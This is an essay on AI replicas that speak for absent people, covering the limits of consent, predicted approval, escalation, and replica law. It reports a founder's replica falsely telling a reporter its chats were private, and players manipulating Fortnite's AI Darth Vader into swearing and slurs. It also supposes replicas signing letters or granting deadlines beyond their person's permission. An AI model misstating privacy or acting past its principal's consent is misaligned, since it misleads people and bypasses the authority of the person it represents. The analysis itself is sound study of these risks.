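# Digital replicas that act for absent people: consent, predicted approval and when to ask

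## Replicas, the people they stand for, and content nobody reviewed

A digital replica is an AI model that speaks or acts as a particular real person, with that person's agreement. (Statutes that use the term usually mean a copy of a voice or face.) Most current replicas are chatbots made by giving a language model a large body of the person's writing and recorded speech. They answer questions in the first person and in that person's manner, sometimes in a copy of their voice. The *represented person* is the person the replica stands for.

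Jeremy Allaire runs Circle, a company that issues a stablecoin, a digital currency that tracks the value of an ordinary one. According to The Star's *Sorry, I'm not available. Talk to the AI me* (2026), a reprint of a New York Times report, Allaire fed an AI agent his podcast interviews, public writing and internal company messages so that it would think and write like him. At first it helped him with drafts, and he liked the results enough to open the "Jeremy Allaire skill" to Circle's more than 1,000 employees. They can now talk a matter through with it before they bring it to him. Allaire sees the drafts before anyone else does, but employees get the agent's answers without him checking them first.

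That answer is *novel content*, which is a statement or act that the represented person has neither produced nor reviewed. Allaire is also *absent*, meaning that he isn't reviewing what the bot says as it says it. Absent people include a busy executive down the corridor as well as someone who is unreachable, incapacitated or dead. The difference between them matters later because an employee can still ask the busy executive tomorrow.

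### Who uses them

Lenny Rachitsky, who hosts a podcast about product management, sends people who want his advice to Lennybot, which has about 100 conversations a day. The New York Times reporter asked it how to launch a peanut brittle company, something Rachitsky has presumably never thought about. It asked who the customers were, and when the reporter said children, it disagreed and said the customers were parents. Sarah Kessler's longer version of the report, *Sorry, I’m not available. Talk to my AI double* (The Straits Times, 2026), also describes the founder of a retail research firm, who charges $30 a month to talk to his double, and a start-up that plans to make replicas of departing employees so that firms keep their knowledge.

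Other executives want to keep their distance from staff, or to be close to them without spending the time. David Sandström, marketing chief of the payments company Klarna, made an avatar that employees can complain to. "I just didn't want to hear the whining," he said in Entrepreneur's *Have a Complaint?* Meta is building a Mark Zuckerberg character to talk with employees and give them feedback in his place. In April, the Irish Times' *Meta builds AI version of Mark Zuckerberg to interact with staff* (2026) described the project as at an early stage, with Zuckerberg helping to train and test it.

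Replicas are also spreading to people with no staff. *Your next job candidate might send an AI twin* (Stoller, 2026) describes TwinCafe, where job seekers upload a résumé, a LinkedIn profile and work samples, and get a link to a "twin" that recruiters can question. Ashutosh Garg, who launched it, wants the twin to "fill in the blanks" about things like career breaks. He also expects recruiters to send their own agents to ask the questions, in which case neither human would be present.

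Demand for digital replicas is uneven. Lou Shipley, who teaches more than 500 students a year at Harvard Business School, offered them his replica for office hours and found that they wanted to talk to him instead. Adam Dorrell, a software executive, trained his on about two million words and was delighted with it, but The Star reported that it never caught on with its intended users.

### Assistants, recordings and impersonations

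Meta has a second project, a "CEO agent" that fetches information for Zuckerberg. The Next Web's *Meta is building an AI version of Mark Zuckerberg* (2026) calls it a tool that "assists him rather than stands in for him", which is the distinction between an assistant and a replica. *Who are you?* (Wellyanto, Isa and colleagues, 2026) makes the same distinction: "personalized agents are tools customized for you; personal agents replicate you". An assistant can use detailed knowledge of its user's preferences and still speak in its own voice.

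The voice matters because it affects whether listeners think the person has spoken. An employee who hears from an assistant that Monday should be fine can ask whether the boss said so, but if the boss's replica says it, then as far as the employee can tell, the boss has said it. Hu, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *When Your Boss Is an AI Bot*, argue that a manager's clone differs from earlier workplace software because it combines a personal likeness with the manager's authority. They held six workshops in which 13 managers and 10 workers invented stories about such clones, and both groups worried about who would answer for what a clone did. Because the workplaces were imagined, the study is evidence of what people fear and hope for, not of what clones have done.

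A recording also differs from a replica because its content is fixed before anyone hears it. AI can make recordings too. In April 2026 Sam Sidhu, chief executive of Customers Bank, told analysts half an hour into an earnings call that his AI clone had delivered his prepared remarks. Burleigh (2026), in *CEO of a $25.9 billion bank had his AI clone lead*, lists similar performances by the heads of Klarna and Zoom. Sidhu's clone reportedly read out a script, so it was closer to a recording than to Allaire's bot, however lifelike its voice. If it had then taken the analysts' questions, it would have become a replica.

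In *Mimetic Models*, McIlroy-Young, Kleinberg and colleagues (2022) use the term "mimetic model" for a model that learns from data on a specific individual and simulates that individual's behaviour in new situations. It is therefore broader than any one of its outputs. They contrast it with deepfakes, which tend to present a static set of behaviours computed in advance. The shared proxy described in *Can You Say This for Me?* (2026) falls in between. It voices points that participants in a group discussion have privately given it, so little beyond the phrasing could be novel.

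Consent separates a replica from an impersonation. In August 2025 the writing tool Grammarly launched "Expert Review", which offered AI-generated edits under the names of well-known writers, including Stephen King and the late Carl Sagan. Authors Guild's *Authors Are Suing Grammarly* reports that the company used hundreds of authors' names without their consent. The company has since withdrawn the feature, and the journalist Julia Angwin filed a class action on 11 March 2026, according to Times Higher Education's *Grammarly faces lawsuit over AI tool using academics’ identities*. Angwin also said in LegalReader's *Journalist Sues Grammarly Over “Expert Review” AI Feature* (2026) that the edits under her name were "making the sentences worse, more complex". Better edits would have resolved that complaint but not the one about consent.

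Replicas used for rehearsal are harder to classify. Employees at Uber built a clone of their chief executive, Dara Khosrowshahi, and HR Grapevine (2026) reported that teams present to "Dara AI" before they present to him. Its remarks seem to commit him to nothing, since he hears the real presentation afterwards. Allaire describes his own bot in much the same way, as a step before reaching him. But if an employee drops an idea because the bot gave it a lukewarm response, Allaire never hears about it, and the bot has in effect turned it down for him.

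### Why nobody reviews the output, and what follows

If owners read everything first, there would be no novel content, but most replicas would be pointless. Rachitsky set up Lennybot because he lacked the time to talk to all the people who use it. If he needed three minutes to check each of its 100 daily conversations, he would spend five hours a day checking them. McIlroy-Young and colleagues call a model of oneself a "force multiplier" that could answer far more email than its owner could, but if the owner had to approve each reply, the owner's time would again limit how many could be sent.

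Live conversation leaves no time to review what a replica says before it speaks. A recording or a summary lets an absent colleague catch up on a meeting, but not contribute while the others are still deciding. In *Speak for Me*, Khan, Kirstein and colleagues (2026) built an AI delegate to contribute in the absent person's place. They tested it on 137 recorded meetings in which four people design a remote control, treating one of the four as absent and replaying the discussion turn by turn. The delegate earned credit if it made a point that the real participant went on to make, within a window of five turns, which is too short to send a draft out for approval and get it back.

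Replicas' answers can often be reviewed afterwards, but that is too late to prevent the harm from some errors. Dara Ladjevardian, who heads the replica company Delphi, links to his own replica in his email signature. In Axios' *Executives love to clone themselves* (2025), a reporter describes asking the replica whether Ladjevardian could see their chat. It said the chat was totally private. Ladjevardian then told the reporter that he could read the chats and that the replica's answer was probably a "bug". He could find such a mistake in the logs, but by then a visitor who believed the replica might have typed something they didn't want him to read.

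So the replica has to compose its own answer, and its archive holds only what the person told other people about other matters. When a recruiter asks a TwinCafe twin about an empty year on a résumé, the uploaded documents may show the gap but not the reason. Any reason the twin gives is then an estimate of what the candidate would say.

A delegate that stays silent is still guessing, because colleagues will assume the absent person has nothing to add. In the remote-control meetings, delegates that worked from a prompt and the transcript alone stayed silent on 51.4% of the occasions when the real participant had a point to make. Khan and colleagues gave their own delegate a running record of the topic, the open questions and each participant's position, and it stayed silent on only 2.5% of them. It recovered 52.2% of the participant's points, up from 26.1%. On nearly half the occasions, it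 spoke but didn't make the participant's point, mostly because it chose the wrong thing to say and rarely because it made something up (0.6%). These delegates ran on GPT-4o, a model from 2024, and newer models may well choose better. The participant might also have been happy with the point the delegate made instead, but the experiment had no way to ask.

### Three questions that come apart

It is tempting to ask simply whether a replica got its person right. That runs together three questions with different answers.

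The scope of a person's consent is the set of acts it permits. Ladjevardian agreed to let his replica talk to strangers, and a question about privacy is an ordinary one for a stranger to ask.

*What would the person approve?* Approval is the person's actual favourable judgment of a particular statement or act. Since nobody has asked them, the replica can work only from predicted approval, an estimate of how likely they would be to say yes. Ladjevardian's consent plausibly covered the conversation, but he still disowned the answer. Conversely, a writer might find an edit by "Expert Review" excellent without ever having agreed to any of it.

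*Who should decide when either of these is unclear?* McIlroy-Young and colleagues distinguish four roles: the target whom the model simulates, the creator who builds it, the operator who uses it and the interactor who deals with it. Allaire fills the first three himself, so doubtful cases should naturally go to him. At Uber, by contrast, the staff built the clone. On TwinCafe, a company runs the platform, the candidate wants the job and the recruiter wants an answer now, and each would settle a doubtful case differently. The replica could also escalate, meaning that it stops and asks its person before going ahead, but this only helps if the person can be reached.

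### Ines and the four requests

In an invented case, Ines heads a health institute and is often out of reach for two weeks at a time for work. Her replica draws on ten years of her email and a long interview. She agreed to let it answer staff and reporters while she is away, but the people who wrote to her over those ten years did not agree to any of this. Wellyanto and colleagues note that the public has already raised this objection to commercial assistants that connect to message archives.

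Ines's replica probably sounds like her. Wellyanto and colleagues built a system from ten years of one author's messages and had 20 friends and colleagues chat with it and with the author, without knowing which was which. They picked out the real author in 13 of 20 rounds, too few to rule out guessing. But the chats were about things like rescuing a baby elephant from the roof of a skyscraper, and Ines's replica gets other kinds of request. Suppose she published an article some years ago in favour of a tax on sugary drinks, and four messages arrive while she is away.

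**(A) A reporter asks for Ines's view of the tax.** If the replica quoted her article and gave its date, it would only be repeating what she published. But the reporter wants a fresh answer in the present tense, and two sentences can't include all the conditions Ines attached to her argument. She may also have changed her mind. If she emailed a colleague about her doubts last year, the replica could repeat a view she no longer holds or reveal a doubt she chose not to publish.

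**(B) Another reporter asks her to comment on a study released yesterday.** The study found that a similar tax abroad had no effect on obesity. The archive contains nothing about it. How Ines usually reads studies is some guide, but she might spot a flaw that nobody else has seen, find the result convincing, or decline to comment until she has examined the data. If the replica guesses wrong, the reporter will have published the comment before she returns.

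**(C) A campaign asks her to sign a public letter calling for the tax.** Even if she would agree with every sentence of it, she might decline to sign. People often decline to sign letters they agree with because of who else has signed or who funds their institute, or because they save their name for a few causes. Readers also take a signature to mean that the signatory decided to lend her name, and Ines has decided nothing, even if the replica predicts her opinions perfectly.

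**(D) A partner university asks to move its deadline for delivering data by three weeks.** This decision involves little opinion, and if Ines has granted a dozen such extensions, her approval may be the easiest of the four to predict. But she agreed to a replica that answers questions, and granting this request would change a commitment between two institutions. The partner will move its staff to other work as soon as it hears yes, while the institute's own analysts wait for the data. When Ines returns, she can correct a misquotation, but she can't recover the three weeks the analysts lost.

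## How far a person's consent reaches

Ines agreed that her replica could answer staff and reporters while she is away. She said nothing about studies that nobody had published yet, or about signing letters. Whether her agreement covers requests B and C depends on what consent does and what sets its limits.

Consent makes permissible an act that would otherwise wrong the person who gives it. Bolinger (2019), in *Moral Risk and Communicating Consent*, uses the example of taking your mug, which wrongs you unless you have agreed to it. Anyone may quote Ines's article with its date without her permission, but it would wrong her to make new statements in her name without it, such as telling a newspaper "I don't find this study convincing" in the first person. She also has to give her permission to somebody, and software can't receive it in the relevant sense. Suppose, then, that the institute's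 press office runs the replica and that she gave her consent to the office.

Dougherty (2021), in *The Scope of Consent*, asks which principle determines what a person's consent covers. Consent is always limited. As Manson points out in an overview with the same title, people who consent keep their rights and make an exception that lets some parties do some things. For example, agreeing to surgery on your ear doesn't permit surgery on your foot.

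### What sets the limits

The most natural answer is that consent covers whatever the person intended it to cover. Woodard, in *Review of Tom Dougherty, The Scope of Consent*, explains that consent matters because it lets people control their own boundaries, and that controlling whether you consent is worth little unless you also control what you consent to. Alexander, Hurd and Westen, in *Consent Does Not Require Communication*, hold that consent is simply a mental attitude, which changes what others may do even if the person never communicates it. They were responding to earlier work in which Dougherty held that consent requires both the attitude and its communication.

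People don't form intentions about every detail of what they consent to, though. Manson imagines a patient who lets a clinician take blood, and the clinician happens to use a syringe from Scotland. The patient had no intention about Scottish syringes, but the clinician doesn't wrong her. Manson's solution is that she only needs to have in mind the type of act that would violate her rights without permission, in this case piercing her skin. Mistakes are a harder problem. Bromwich (2023), in a review also titled *The Scope of Consent*, describes someone who tells a friend to borrow their car only because they wrongly believe it won't start. They never intended the friend to drive it, but it is hard to believe that the friend who drives off has taken it without permission. According to Woodard's summary, Dougherty concludes that public meaning overrides private intention when the two conflict.

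Another answer is based on what the two sides communicated. Millum and Bromwich (2018), in *Understanding, Communication, and Consent*, argue that both must share an understanding of how the boundaries between them will change, and that the permission extends as far as this understanding does. They needn't picture the same thing. A patient who agrees to a needle may imagine a thin one while the doctor has a thick biopsy needle in mind. Context supplies what they leave unsaid, so "needle" in a clinic means a medical needle, not a gramophone needle.

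Dougherty rejects this answer because it implies that a person who leaves a note giving permission hasn't consented until someone reads it. The alternative is the Due Diligence Principle, which Ichikawa (2022), in *Abstract Methods, Duties of Care, and the Scope of Consent*, quotes in full. It places an act within the scope of someone's consent if and only if:

1. the person has consented and has not revoked the consent;
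2. the available reliable evidence sufficiently supports the interpretation that they intend their consent to apply to this act; and
3. the evidence that the recipient would have after making the checks they owe the person also sufficiently supports it.

Evidence of how far a person's consent reaches includes conventions, the conversation and what the recipient knows about the person. According to Woodard, how much evidence is enough depends partly on how bad a misunderstanding would be. Dougherty's underlying idea is that recipients can cite the consent when the person asks them to justify what they did.

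Ichikawa objects that this confuses permission with evidence of permission. Suppose a patient agrees to a biopsy in faltering English, and the doctor isn't sure the patient understood. The principle implies that the patient's consent doesn't cover the biopsy until the doctor investigates, but does afterwards, even if the doctor only looked into how the patient usually talks and the patient did nothing further. Ichikawa thinks the patient may have consented all along, and that the doctor has a separate duty to make sure. Bromwich complains that the principle settles little by itself, because it doesn't specify what people must reasonably accept as evidence, how much checking is enough or which stakes count as high.

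### The comment and the signature

Take the comment on the new study first. Suppose Ines privately meant the replica to stick to views she has already published, but told the press office only that it could "answer reporters". On the intention account, the comment is outside her consent. The communication account agrees if the office took her to mean any question in her field, because the understanding they share then covers only the published views. (If she had merely pictured questions about her article, without meaning to exclude others, the comment could be inside.)

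On Dougherty's account, what Ines privately meant doesn't settle how far her consent reaches. "Answer reporters" ordinarily includes questions about this week's news, and heads of institutes often comment on new studies. But the office may also know that Ines likes to see the data before she judges a study, and it could have asked her about this before she left. Since a published verdict is hard to take back, the evidence probably supports a reply that she is travelling and can't comment yet, but not "I find this unconvincing".

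The press office, or the company that wrote the set-up form, was in a better position than Ines to raise the question of limits. Manson discusses a patient with a phobia of Scottish things who keeps quiet about it. Those who take consent to be a public act can reply that the clinician doesn't wrong her, since people ought to speak up when they depart from what everyone takes for granted. That reasoning works poorly for replicas, because people don't yet take much for granted about them. It isn't settled whether a replica that "answers reporters" restates old opinions or produces new ones, so Ines had no norm to depart from.

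The accounts disagree in the other direction about the signature. If Ines decides on the plane that the replica may sign the campaign's letter but tells nobody, the signature doesn't wrong her on Alexander and colleagues' account. Bolinger explains that theorists of this kind still blame anyone who acts without good reason to believe the person has consented, so the office would be blameworthy for a permitted act. On the other two accounts, her consent doesn't cover the signature. Ichikawa recounts a similar case from Dougherty, in which an anarchist is willing to let others use their car but has never said so, and a stranger breaks in and takes it for a ride.

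Suppose instead that Ines emails the office from the airport to say the replica can sign, nobody opens the email, and the replica signs anyway. She has permitted nothing on the communication account, but she probably has on Dougherty's, because consent doesn't depend on anyone receiving it and evidence can be available to people who haven't noticed it. Bromwich thinks this result is wrong because recipients need good reason of their own to believe they have permission. *Consent, uptake, and wronging* (2025) defends a similar view, that anyone who acts without recognising that a person has consented violates a duty to that person to let their consent constrain what one does. If that is right, the office can wrong Ines with a signature she wanted, because it set up a system that signs whatever fits her opinions without checking for permission, and had her permission only by luck.

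Healey (2022) gives a reason to care about this in *Consent, Interaction, and the Value of Shared Understanding*. A woman who could block unwanted contact with a magical barrier would have full control over what happened to her, but if she needed the barrier with her own husband, something would be badly wrong between them. Healey is writing about close relationships, so the point applies less strongly to Ines and a press office.

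For replicas the intention account is the weakest of the three. Bolinger argues that others must be able to observe consent if people are to rely on it; otherwise a surgeon who acted on a patient's sincere-sounding request would still risk doing the patient a serious wrong. The press office can't see into Ines's head, and the replica works from a written record. Ichikawa's separation of permission from the duty to check is more useful here than Dougherty's single test, because it leaves room for two different complaints. Ines can say of the signature that she never gave the office that power. As for the comment, she might concede that her words covered it and still say that the office should have asked. (None of these accounts relies on hypothetical consent, meaning what she would have agreed to if someone had asked.)

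### Specific, broad and dynamic consent

Biobanks, which store blood, tissue and genetic data for research, have a similar problem. Donors consent when they give the sample, and researchers may reuse it for years in projects nobody had thought of at the time.

Under *specific consent*, donors agree to each project separately, after hearing what it involves. This leaves little doubt about what they permitted, but someone has to find them again for each new project. For a replica, it would mean asking Ines to review every answer.

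*Broad consent* asks donors to agree once to a class of uses. Manson argues that people can permit research without knowing which research, and that their permission still has limits. For example, it doesn't allow the biobank to sell their data or let the police use it. But Manson distinguishes consent from *informed* consent, a medical doctrine that requires researchers to provide a good deal of specific information, and broad consent may be consent without being informed consent. Someone also has to decide whether a borderline project belongs to the class. Biobanks commonly leave this to an ethics committee, which has weeks to decide, whereas a replica has to classify a reporter's question in seconds with no committee to consult.

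*Dynamic consent* lets donors learn about new uses and change their choices over time, usually through a website or an app. They can give broad consent to some kinds of research and ask for a say over others. This requires their continuing attention and doesn't settle how to interpret their silence. That is a serious gap for Ines, because the replica needs answers when she can't be reached.

Broad consent is also riskier for replicas than for biobanks because a replica speaks for the person, while a blood sample doesn't speak for its donor. To a donor, one cancer study looks much like another, but two press comments made under the same broad permission can affect Ines's reputation very differently. She could reasonably give broad consent to answers that her published work already contains and insist on a specific yes for each signature.

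### Consenting to what nobody can foresee

Pistilli and Trevelin (2025), in *Can AI be Consentful?*, doubt that any such arrangement could work. They call the difficulty the "scope problem", and their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Valid consent must be informed, so people must be able to foresee and weigh the uses they permit.
2. A generative model built from a person's data can produce countless outputs, many of them in contexts that the person could not have anticipated.
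3. No consent process can describe all these outputs beforehand, and even the developers often can't predict them.
4. So people can consent to the initial use of their data, but they can't give informed consent to what the model goes on to produce.

One example is a voice actor who records speech for audiobooks. A model trained on those recordings could also imitate the actor endorsing a politician or giving financial advice.

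The second and third premises are true of any capable replica, but the first is the problem. Nobody foresees every use of a camera they lend, and a minister who appoints a spokesperson authorises the briefings without knowing what the spokesperson will say or which crises will come up. Manson calls this feature of consent "open-but-bounded". A request for five red apples leaves open which apples, but green ones won't do. Millum and Bromwich make the same point about drug trials, where patients can consent to an experimental vaccine although the trial exists to find out what it does. Patients need to understand how their consent changes what others may do to them.

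The voice actor's case even counts against the argument. If permission to narrate audiobooks doesn't cover a political endorsement, then the permission had limits. The actor understood it well enough, and somebody exceeded it.

But appointing a spokesperson is safer than switching on a replica. Spokespeople know their brief, can tell when a question falls outside it, and can promise to come back with an answer. They also speak in their own voice, so the minister can later say that they got it wrong. Ines's replica speaks as Ines, which makes its mistakes harder for her to disown. Her permission therefore has to separate kinds of comment that differ in ways that matter to her. Permission for "answering reporters" doesn't do this, since it covers both repeating her published view and judging a study she has never seen. She needn't foresee each comment, but she does need to know that the replica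 will produce opinions she has never expressed. If nobody told her that, her consent plausibly doesn't cover those opinions.

Two of Pistilli and Trevelin's other points still hold despite this reply. First, software can infer things people never disclosed. They cite the retailer Target, which worked out from a teenager's purchases that she was pregnant and sent her advertisements for baby products before her father knew. Ines's replica could similarly infer from her emails a doubt she never stated in any one of them, and reveal it to a reporter just by answering questions. Second, models change. If the company behind the replica moves it to a new model in March, the permission Ines gave in January may apply to something that behaves differently from the replica she tried out.

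### A five-part test for duplicates

Consent is one of five conditions in the *minimally viable permissibility principle*, which the philosophers John Danaher and Sven Nyholm designed to win agreement from people with different ethical views. The principle covers "digital duplicates", their term for partial and at least semi-autonomous digital recreations of real people. Under the principle, meeting all five conditions is enough to make creating and using a duplicate permissible, but a duplicate that fails one may still be permissible on other grounds.

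The first condition is informed consent to the duplicate's creation and continuing use. The person must know who is copying them and for what purpose. They should be able to try the duplicate before strangers do, they can withdraw their consent at any time, and they must consent again if anyone plans to change the duplicate's form or use. Danaher and Nyholm concede that people may dispute what counts as a new use. This is the difficulty for Ines, because commenting on yesterday's study could be a new use or one more case of answering reporters. The condition also covers only the person being copied, so it doesn't require consent from the colleagues whose messages are in Ines's archive.

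The duplicate must also have some positive value of a kind others can recognise. Amusing its owner is enough, but a fraudster's profits don't count. This requirement is so easy to meet that it will rarely decide a case.

The transparency condition requires that people know they are dealing with a duplicate. The reporter in request B may know this, but the newspaper's readers won't if it prints "Ines said". A list of signatories has even less room for a note that software added one of the names. The condition works best for words that stay inside the conversation, but much of what a replica tells a reporter is meant for publication.

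Danaher and Nyholm expect the fourth condition, appropriate steps to reduce harm, to be the hardest to meet, because digital objects are easy to copy and their owners can lose control of them. By default, they place the burden on whoever has the most control over the duplicate's effects. They leave open how much risk is acceptable. The condition may win wide agreement partly because people interpret "appropriate" differently.

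The last condition excludes situations that morally require the real person. Danaher and Nyholm give the example of someone who is too busy to talk with their spouse in the evenings and sends a duplicate instead. The signature in request C looks like another example. Danaher and Nyholm add that expectations about when the real person is required vary between cultures and change over time. Offices have long used machines to sign routine letters for their bosses. But if readers came to assume that replicas do the signing, they would learn less from Ines's name about what she had decided, and the campaign would have less reason to want it.

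A duplicate that meets all five conditions can still do something its person never permitted. The principle is much more useful for deciding whether to create and use a duplicate in a given context than for deciding what it may then say. Under the principle, using Ines's replica to handle the press could be acceptable, but that wouldn't settle whether she permitted this comment on this study.

### Taking consent back

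Danaher and Nyholm hold that the person can always withdraw consent, and under Dougherty's first clause consent lapses once the person revokes it. Withdrawal ends the permission only from that moment, so a comment that Ines permitted last week still counts as one she permitted.

How much can be undone depends on how Ines's emails have been used. The press office can switch the replica off in a minute. If the replica looks up her emails each time it answers, deleting the archive stops it from using them. Training is harder to reverse. Pistilli and Trevelin argue that once personal data has shaped a model's parameters, removing its influence is very hard without retraining. They describe "machine unlearning" methods that divide the training data into pieces so that developers can remove some of it more selectively, but these methods are costly at scale and don't remove text that is already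 in circulation. If a model was trained for Ines alone, the office can delete the whole model. Removing her influence is harder if a company has also used her emails to improve a model it shares among its customers.

Publication is even harder to reverse. The newspaper can correct the comment, but other outlets may have copied it, and some people who read the first version will never see the second. The campaign can take Ines's name off its website, but it may already have delivered the letter. And if she asks the campaign to remove her name, people may conclude that she has turned against the tax, when she never decided to sign.

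Dougherty and Ichikawa agree that revoking consent doesn't require the other side to notice. If Ines emails the office on Sunday night to withdraw her consent and nobody reads it until Tuesday, the replica speaks without her permission all Monday, although the office may not be to blame. A switch that she can operate herself would remove most of that delay, provided she has a signal.

Since withdrawal often comes too late, it makes sense to set limits at the start. Some limits concern time. Manson asks whether someone who says yes to a kiss has agreed to one twenty years later, and a permission that Ines gave for one trip shouldn't automatically carry over to the next. Chadha, in *Conditional Consent*, distinguishes conditions on what a person permits from conditions on whether they permit anything at all. "Answer reporters, but not about new research" limits what Ines permits, so a replica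 that breaks it oversteps only in that answer. "Answer reporters only while someone reads the logs every evening" can be a condition on whether she permits any answers at all. If it is, and the office stops reading the logs, the replica has no permission to say anything to reporters, including routine answers that Ines would have been happy with.

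## How laws, contracts and product settings limit a replica

Actors needed written limits on replicas before executives did, because a studio that has scanned an actor's face and voice can make the copy perform scenes the actor never played. Most current rules grew out of the dispute over this practice, and they only partly fit a replica like Ines's.

### What California expects of a contract

California's AB 2602 covers contracts for "personal or professional services", which can include office work as well as film, and applies to replica performances recorded since 1 January 2025. It doesn't ban replicas. Under the California Legislature's *Labor Code section 927*, a contract clause about a replica is unenforceable if all of the following are true:

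1. The clause allows someone to create and use a digital replica of the person's voice or likeness in place of work the person would otherwise have done in person.
2. The clause lacks a "reasonably specific description" of the replica's intended uses.
3. The person had neither a lawyer who negotiated the replica rights, with the terms set out clearly in a contract the person signed or initialled, nor a union whose collective agreement expressly deals with replicas.

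The words "in place of work" fit an actor whose copy plays the scene instead better than they fit Lennybot. Lenny Rachitsky has no time for the bot's 100 daily conversations, so it is hard to say that he would otherwise have held them in person. The law might therefore not apply at all to a clause covering a bot like that.

The statute doesn't define "reasonably specific". A clause that allows the copy to read out the agreed scripts of six training videos is surely specific enough, unlike one that allows "all uses in all media". "Answer reporters" falls between these because it names an activity and an audience but no subjects.

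A clause that doesn't describe the replica's intended uses remains enforceable for uses consistent with the contract and with "the fundamental character of the photography or soundtrack as recorded or performed". A studio can therefore clean up a muffled line without having described the repair in advance. According to the Joint Policy Committee (2024), which bargains with actors on behalf of advertisers, the Motion Picture Association first opposed the bill because it might interfere with ordinary post-production, and became neutral after legislators amended it. The exception helps little with a chatbot, because there is no original performance to compare its answers with.

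Lawyers have read the representation condition in different ways. The Joint Policy Committee's summary treats the description as compulsory. The law firm Perkins Coie rejects a stricter reading, under which an enforceable clause needs both the description and a lawyer or union, as contrary to the law's plain language. The Daily Journal, a legal newspaper, also concludes that a clause fails only if all three conditions are met. The law's text supports Perkins Coie and the Daily Journal, so the description is a weaker protection than it sounds. If Ines's own lawyer negotiated a clause reading "any use the institute sees fit", and she initialled it, AB 2602 would not make it unenforceable.

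When a clause fails, it fails only for new performances by the replica. The rest of the contract stands, including any promise of exclusivity, so the studio may still be able to stop the actor from working for a competitor. The section sets no fine, and whether the actor can sue over a replica that performed anyway depends on other laws.

### Which rules reach the words

The phrase "reasonably specific description" appeared in the 2023 contract between SAG-AFTRA, the American actors' union, and film and television studios before it appeared in California law. The Joint Policy Committee notes that California's AB 2602 mirrors that contract. Under the contract, which was to run until June 2026, a studio didn't need fresh consent for digital changes if the performance stayed substantially as scripted, performed or recorded. The union also distinguishes replicas made with the performer's participation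 from those that someone else makes from existing recordings (Binker Cosen, 2026, *Illusions of Control*). Ines's replica would fall partly into each category, since it draws on an interview she gave for the purpose and on ten years of email she wrote for other reasons.

New York has had a similar contract rule since January 2025, but its definition of a replica looks narrower. As Binker Cosen quotes it, the simulation must be so close that a layperson couldn't readily tell it from the real voice or likeness. A clone that is recognisably Ines but wouldn't be mistaken for her could fall outside that definition.

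Tennessee's ELVIS Act, in force since July 2024, added voices, including simulated ones, to the state's existing protection of people's names, photographs and likenesses. People can sue over unauthorised use. The act doesn't require a permission to describe the intended uses, so one broad permission may be enough.

The U.S. Senate's *NO FAKES Act of 2026* (2026), as the Judiciary Committee reported it in June, would create a national right to control replicas of one's voice and visual likeness. A living adult could license a replica for at most ten years, and the licence would have to be in writing and describe the intended uses reasonably specifically. Unlike in California, a vague licence would be invalid even if the person had hired a lawyer. A union contract that addresses replicas would replace these requirements.

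The bill as introduced accepted a signature from the person's "authorized representative", but the committee's version also requires a living adult's own signature. Under that version, neither Ines's assistant nor the replica itself could license the replica for her. But recordings made under a licence she had signed could stay in use on the same terms after it ended, so here too, withdrawing consent would come too late to stop their use.

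NO FAKES is still a bill. Roll Call's *AI deepfakes bill advanced by Senate Judiciary Committee* (2026) reported its progress on 18 June, but Senator Ted Cruz blocked it on the Senate floor on 30 September, according to Raw Story's *Ted Cruz torpedoes fellow Republican's signature bill on the Senate floor* (2026). If passed, the bill would override future state laws on replicas, one of the aims listed in *Blackburn, Coons, Salazar, Dean, Colleagues Introduce Revised Version of NO FAKES Act* (2026), from Senator Marsha Blackburn's office. The same document names SAG-AFTRA, Disney and OpenAI among the bill's supporters.

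All four statutes, passed or proposed, are about how a person looks or sounds. California's definition and the federal one both require a recording, image, audiovisual work or transmission that people can readily identify as the person's voice or visual likeness. If Ines's replica answers the reporter by email, there is no such thing, however much the email sounds like her. If it telephones the reporter in a copy of her voice, the same sentences could bring these laws into play. NO FAKES would still apply only to replicas that someone makes available to the public, so a talking version of Jeremy Allaire's bot, open only to his employees, would probably fall outside it. (Tennessee's protection of names comes closest to the signature in request C, but it is aimed at things like advertising and fund-raising.)

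Even when a law applies, the legal question is whether Ines authorised this use of her voice, not whether she agrees with what the replica said. The replica's words matter only if the description of intended uses addresses what it may say. For example, "to answer questions about my published articles" limits what the replica may say, but "for press relations" would let it say almost anything.

### Darth Vader in Fortnite

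In May 2025 Epic Games added a Darth Vader that players could talk to in its online game Fortnite. The character had the voice of James Earl Jones, who had died the year before. The law firm Proskauer notes that Jones had reportedly signed over the rights to his voice. Disney said the work was done "in close consultation" with his family, who said he had always wanted fans of all ages to keep hearing Vader's voice.

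The permission concerned Jones's voice, but Epic said, according to Kotaku, that Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash model generated Vader's replies and a model from the speech company ElevenLabs turned them into sound. Nobody reviewed a reply before players heard it. Vader was a replica of Jones's voice and not of his opinions, since Jones had only played the character and the replies weren't estimates of what he himself would say. But it still produced new content, as a replica of his opinions would.

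Players immediately tried to make Fortnite's AI Darth Vader misbehave. Kotaku describes a clip in which a streamer swore while asking Vader about food. Vader repeated the swear words, then called such vulgarity unbecoming. PC Gamer's *Fortnite added an AI-powered Darth Vader* reported that players also got it to say slurs. In a statement carried in GamesRadar+'s *Fortnite adds a generative AI Darth Vader*, Epic said it had "pushed a hotfix within 30 minutes" and that the swearing shouldn't happen again.

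Anyone could have predicted that Jones's family would object to slurs in his voice, but no check reliably applied that prediction to each line. The clip suggests why such a check is hard to write. A list of banned words would have stopped Vader's reply, but a rule against vulgarity might have allowed it because Vader was complaining about vulgarity.

The Jones family could waive its own objections to the voice, but not other people's. On 19 May, SAG-AFTRA filed its *Charge Against Employer* (2025) against Llama Productions, an Epic subsidiary, with the National Labor Relations Board, the federal agency that handles disputes between employers and unions. In a statement, SAG-AFTRA celebrated the right of performers and their estates to control their replicas, but objected that Llama had replaced human performers without notifying the union or bargaining with it. The statement also mentioned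 the actors who used to imitate Vader's voice in video games.

In an April 2026 update to *SAG-AFTRA Files Unfair Labor Practice Charge Over AI Darth Vader In Fortnite*, Carcasole describes "Conversations", an experimental Epic feature that builds on the technology behind Vader. It lets people who make their own Fortnite games add AI characters that talk with players. Epic's filters therefore have to work for characters that other people invent.

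### Restrictions that people write themselves

OpenAI's video app Sora, launched on 30 September 2025, came closer to letting Ines set her own limits. People could record a short clip of themselves and then let others put their likeness into AI-generated videos. The original controls mainly let them choose who could do this: only themselves, people they approved, mutual followers or everyone. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, chose everyone, and one of the best-known resulting videos showed him shoplifting computer chips.

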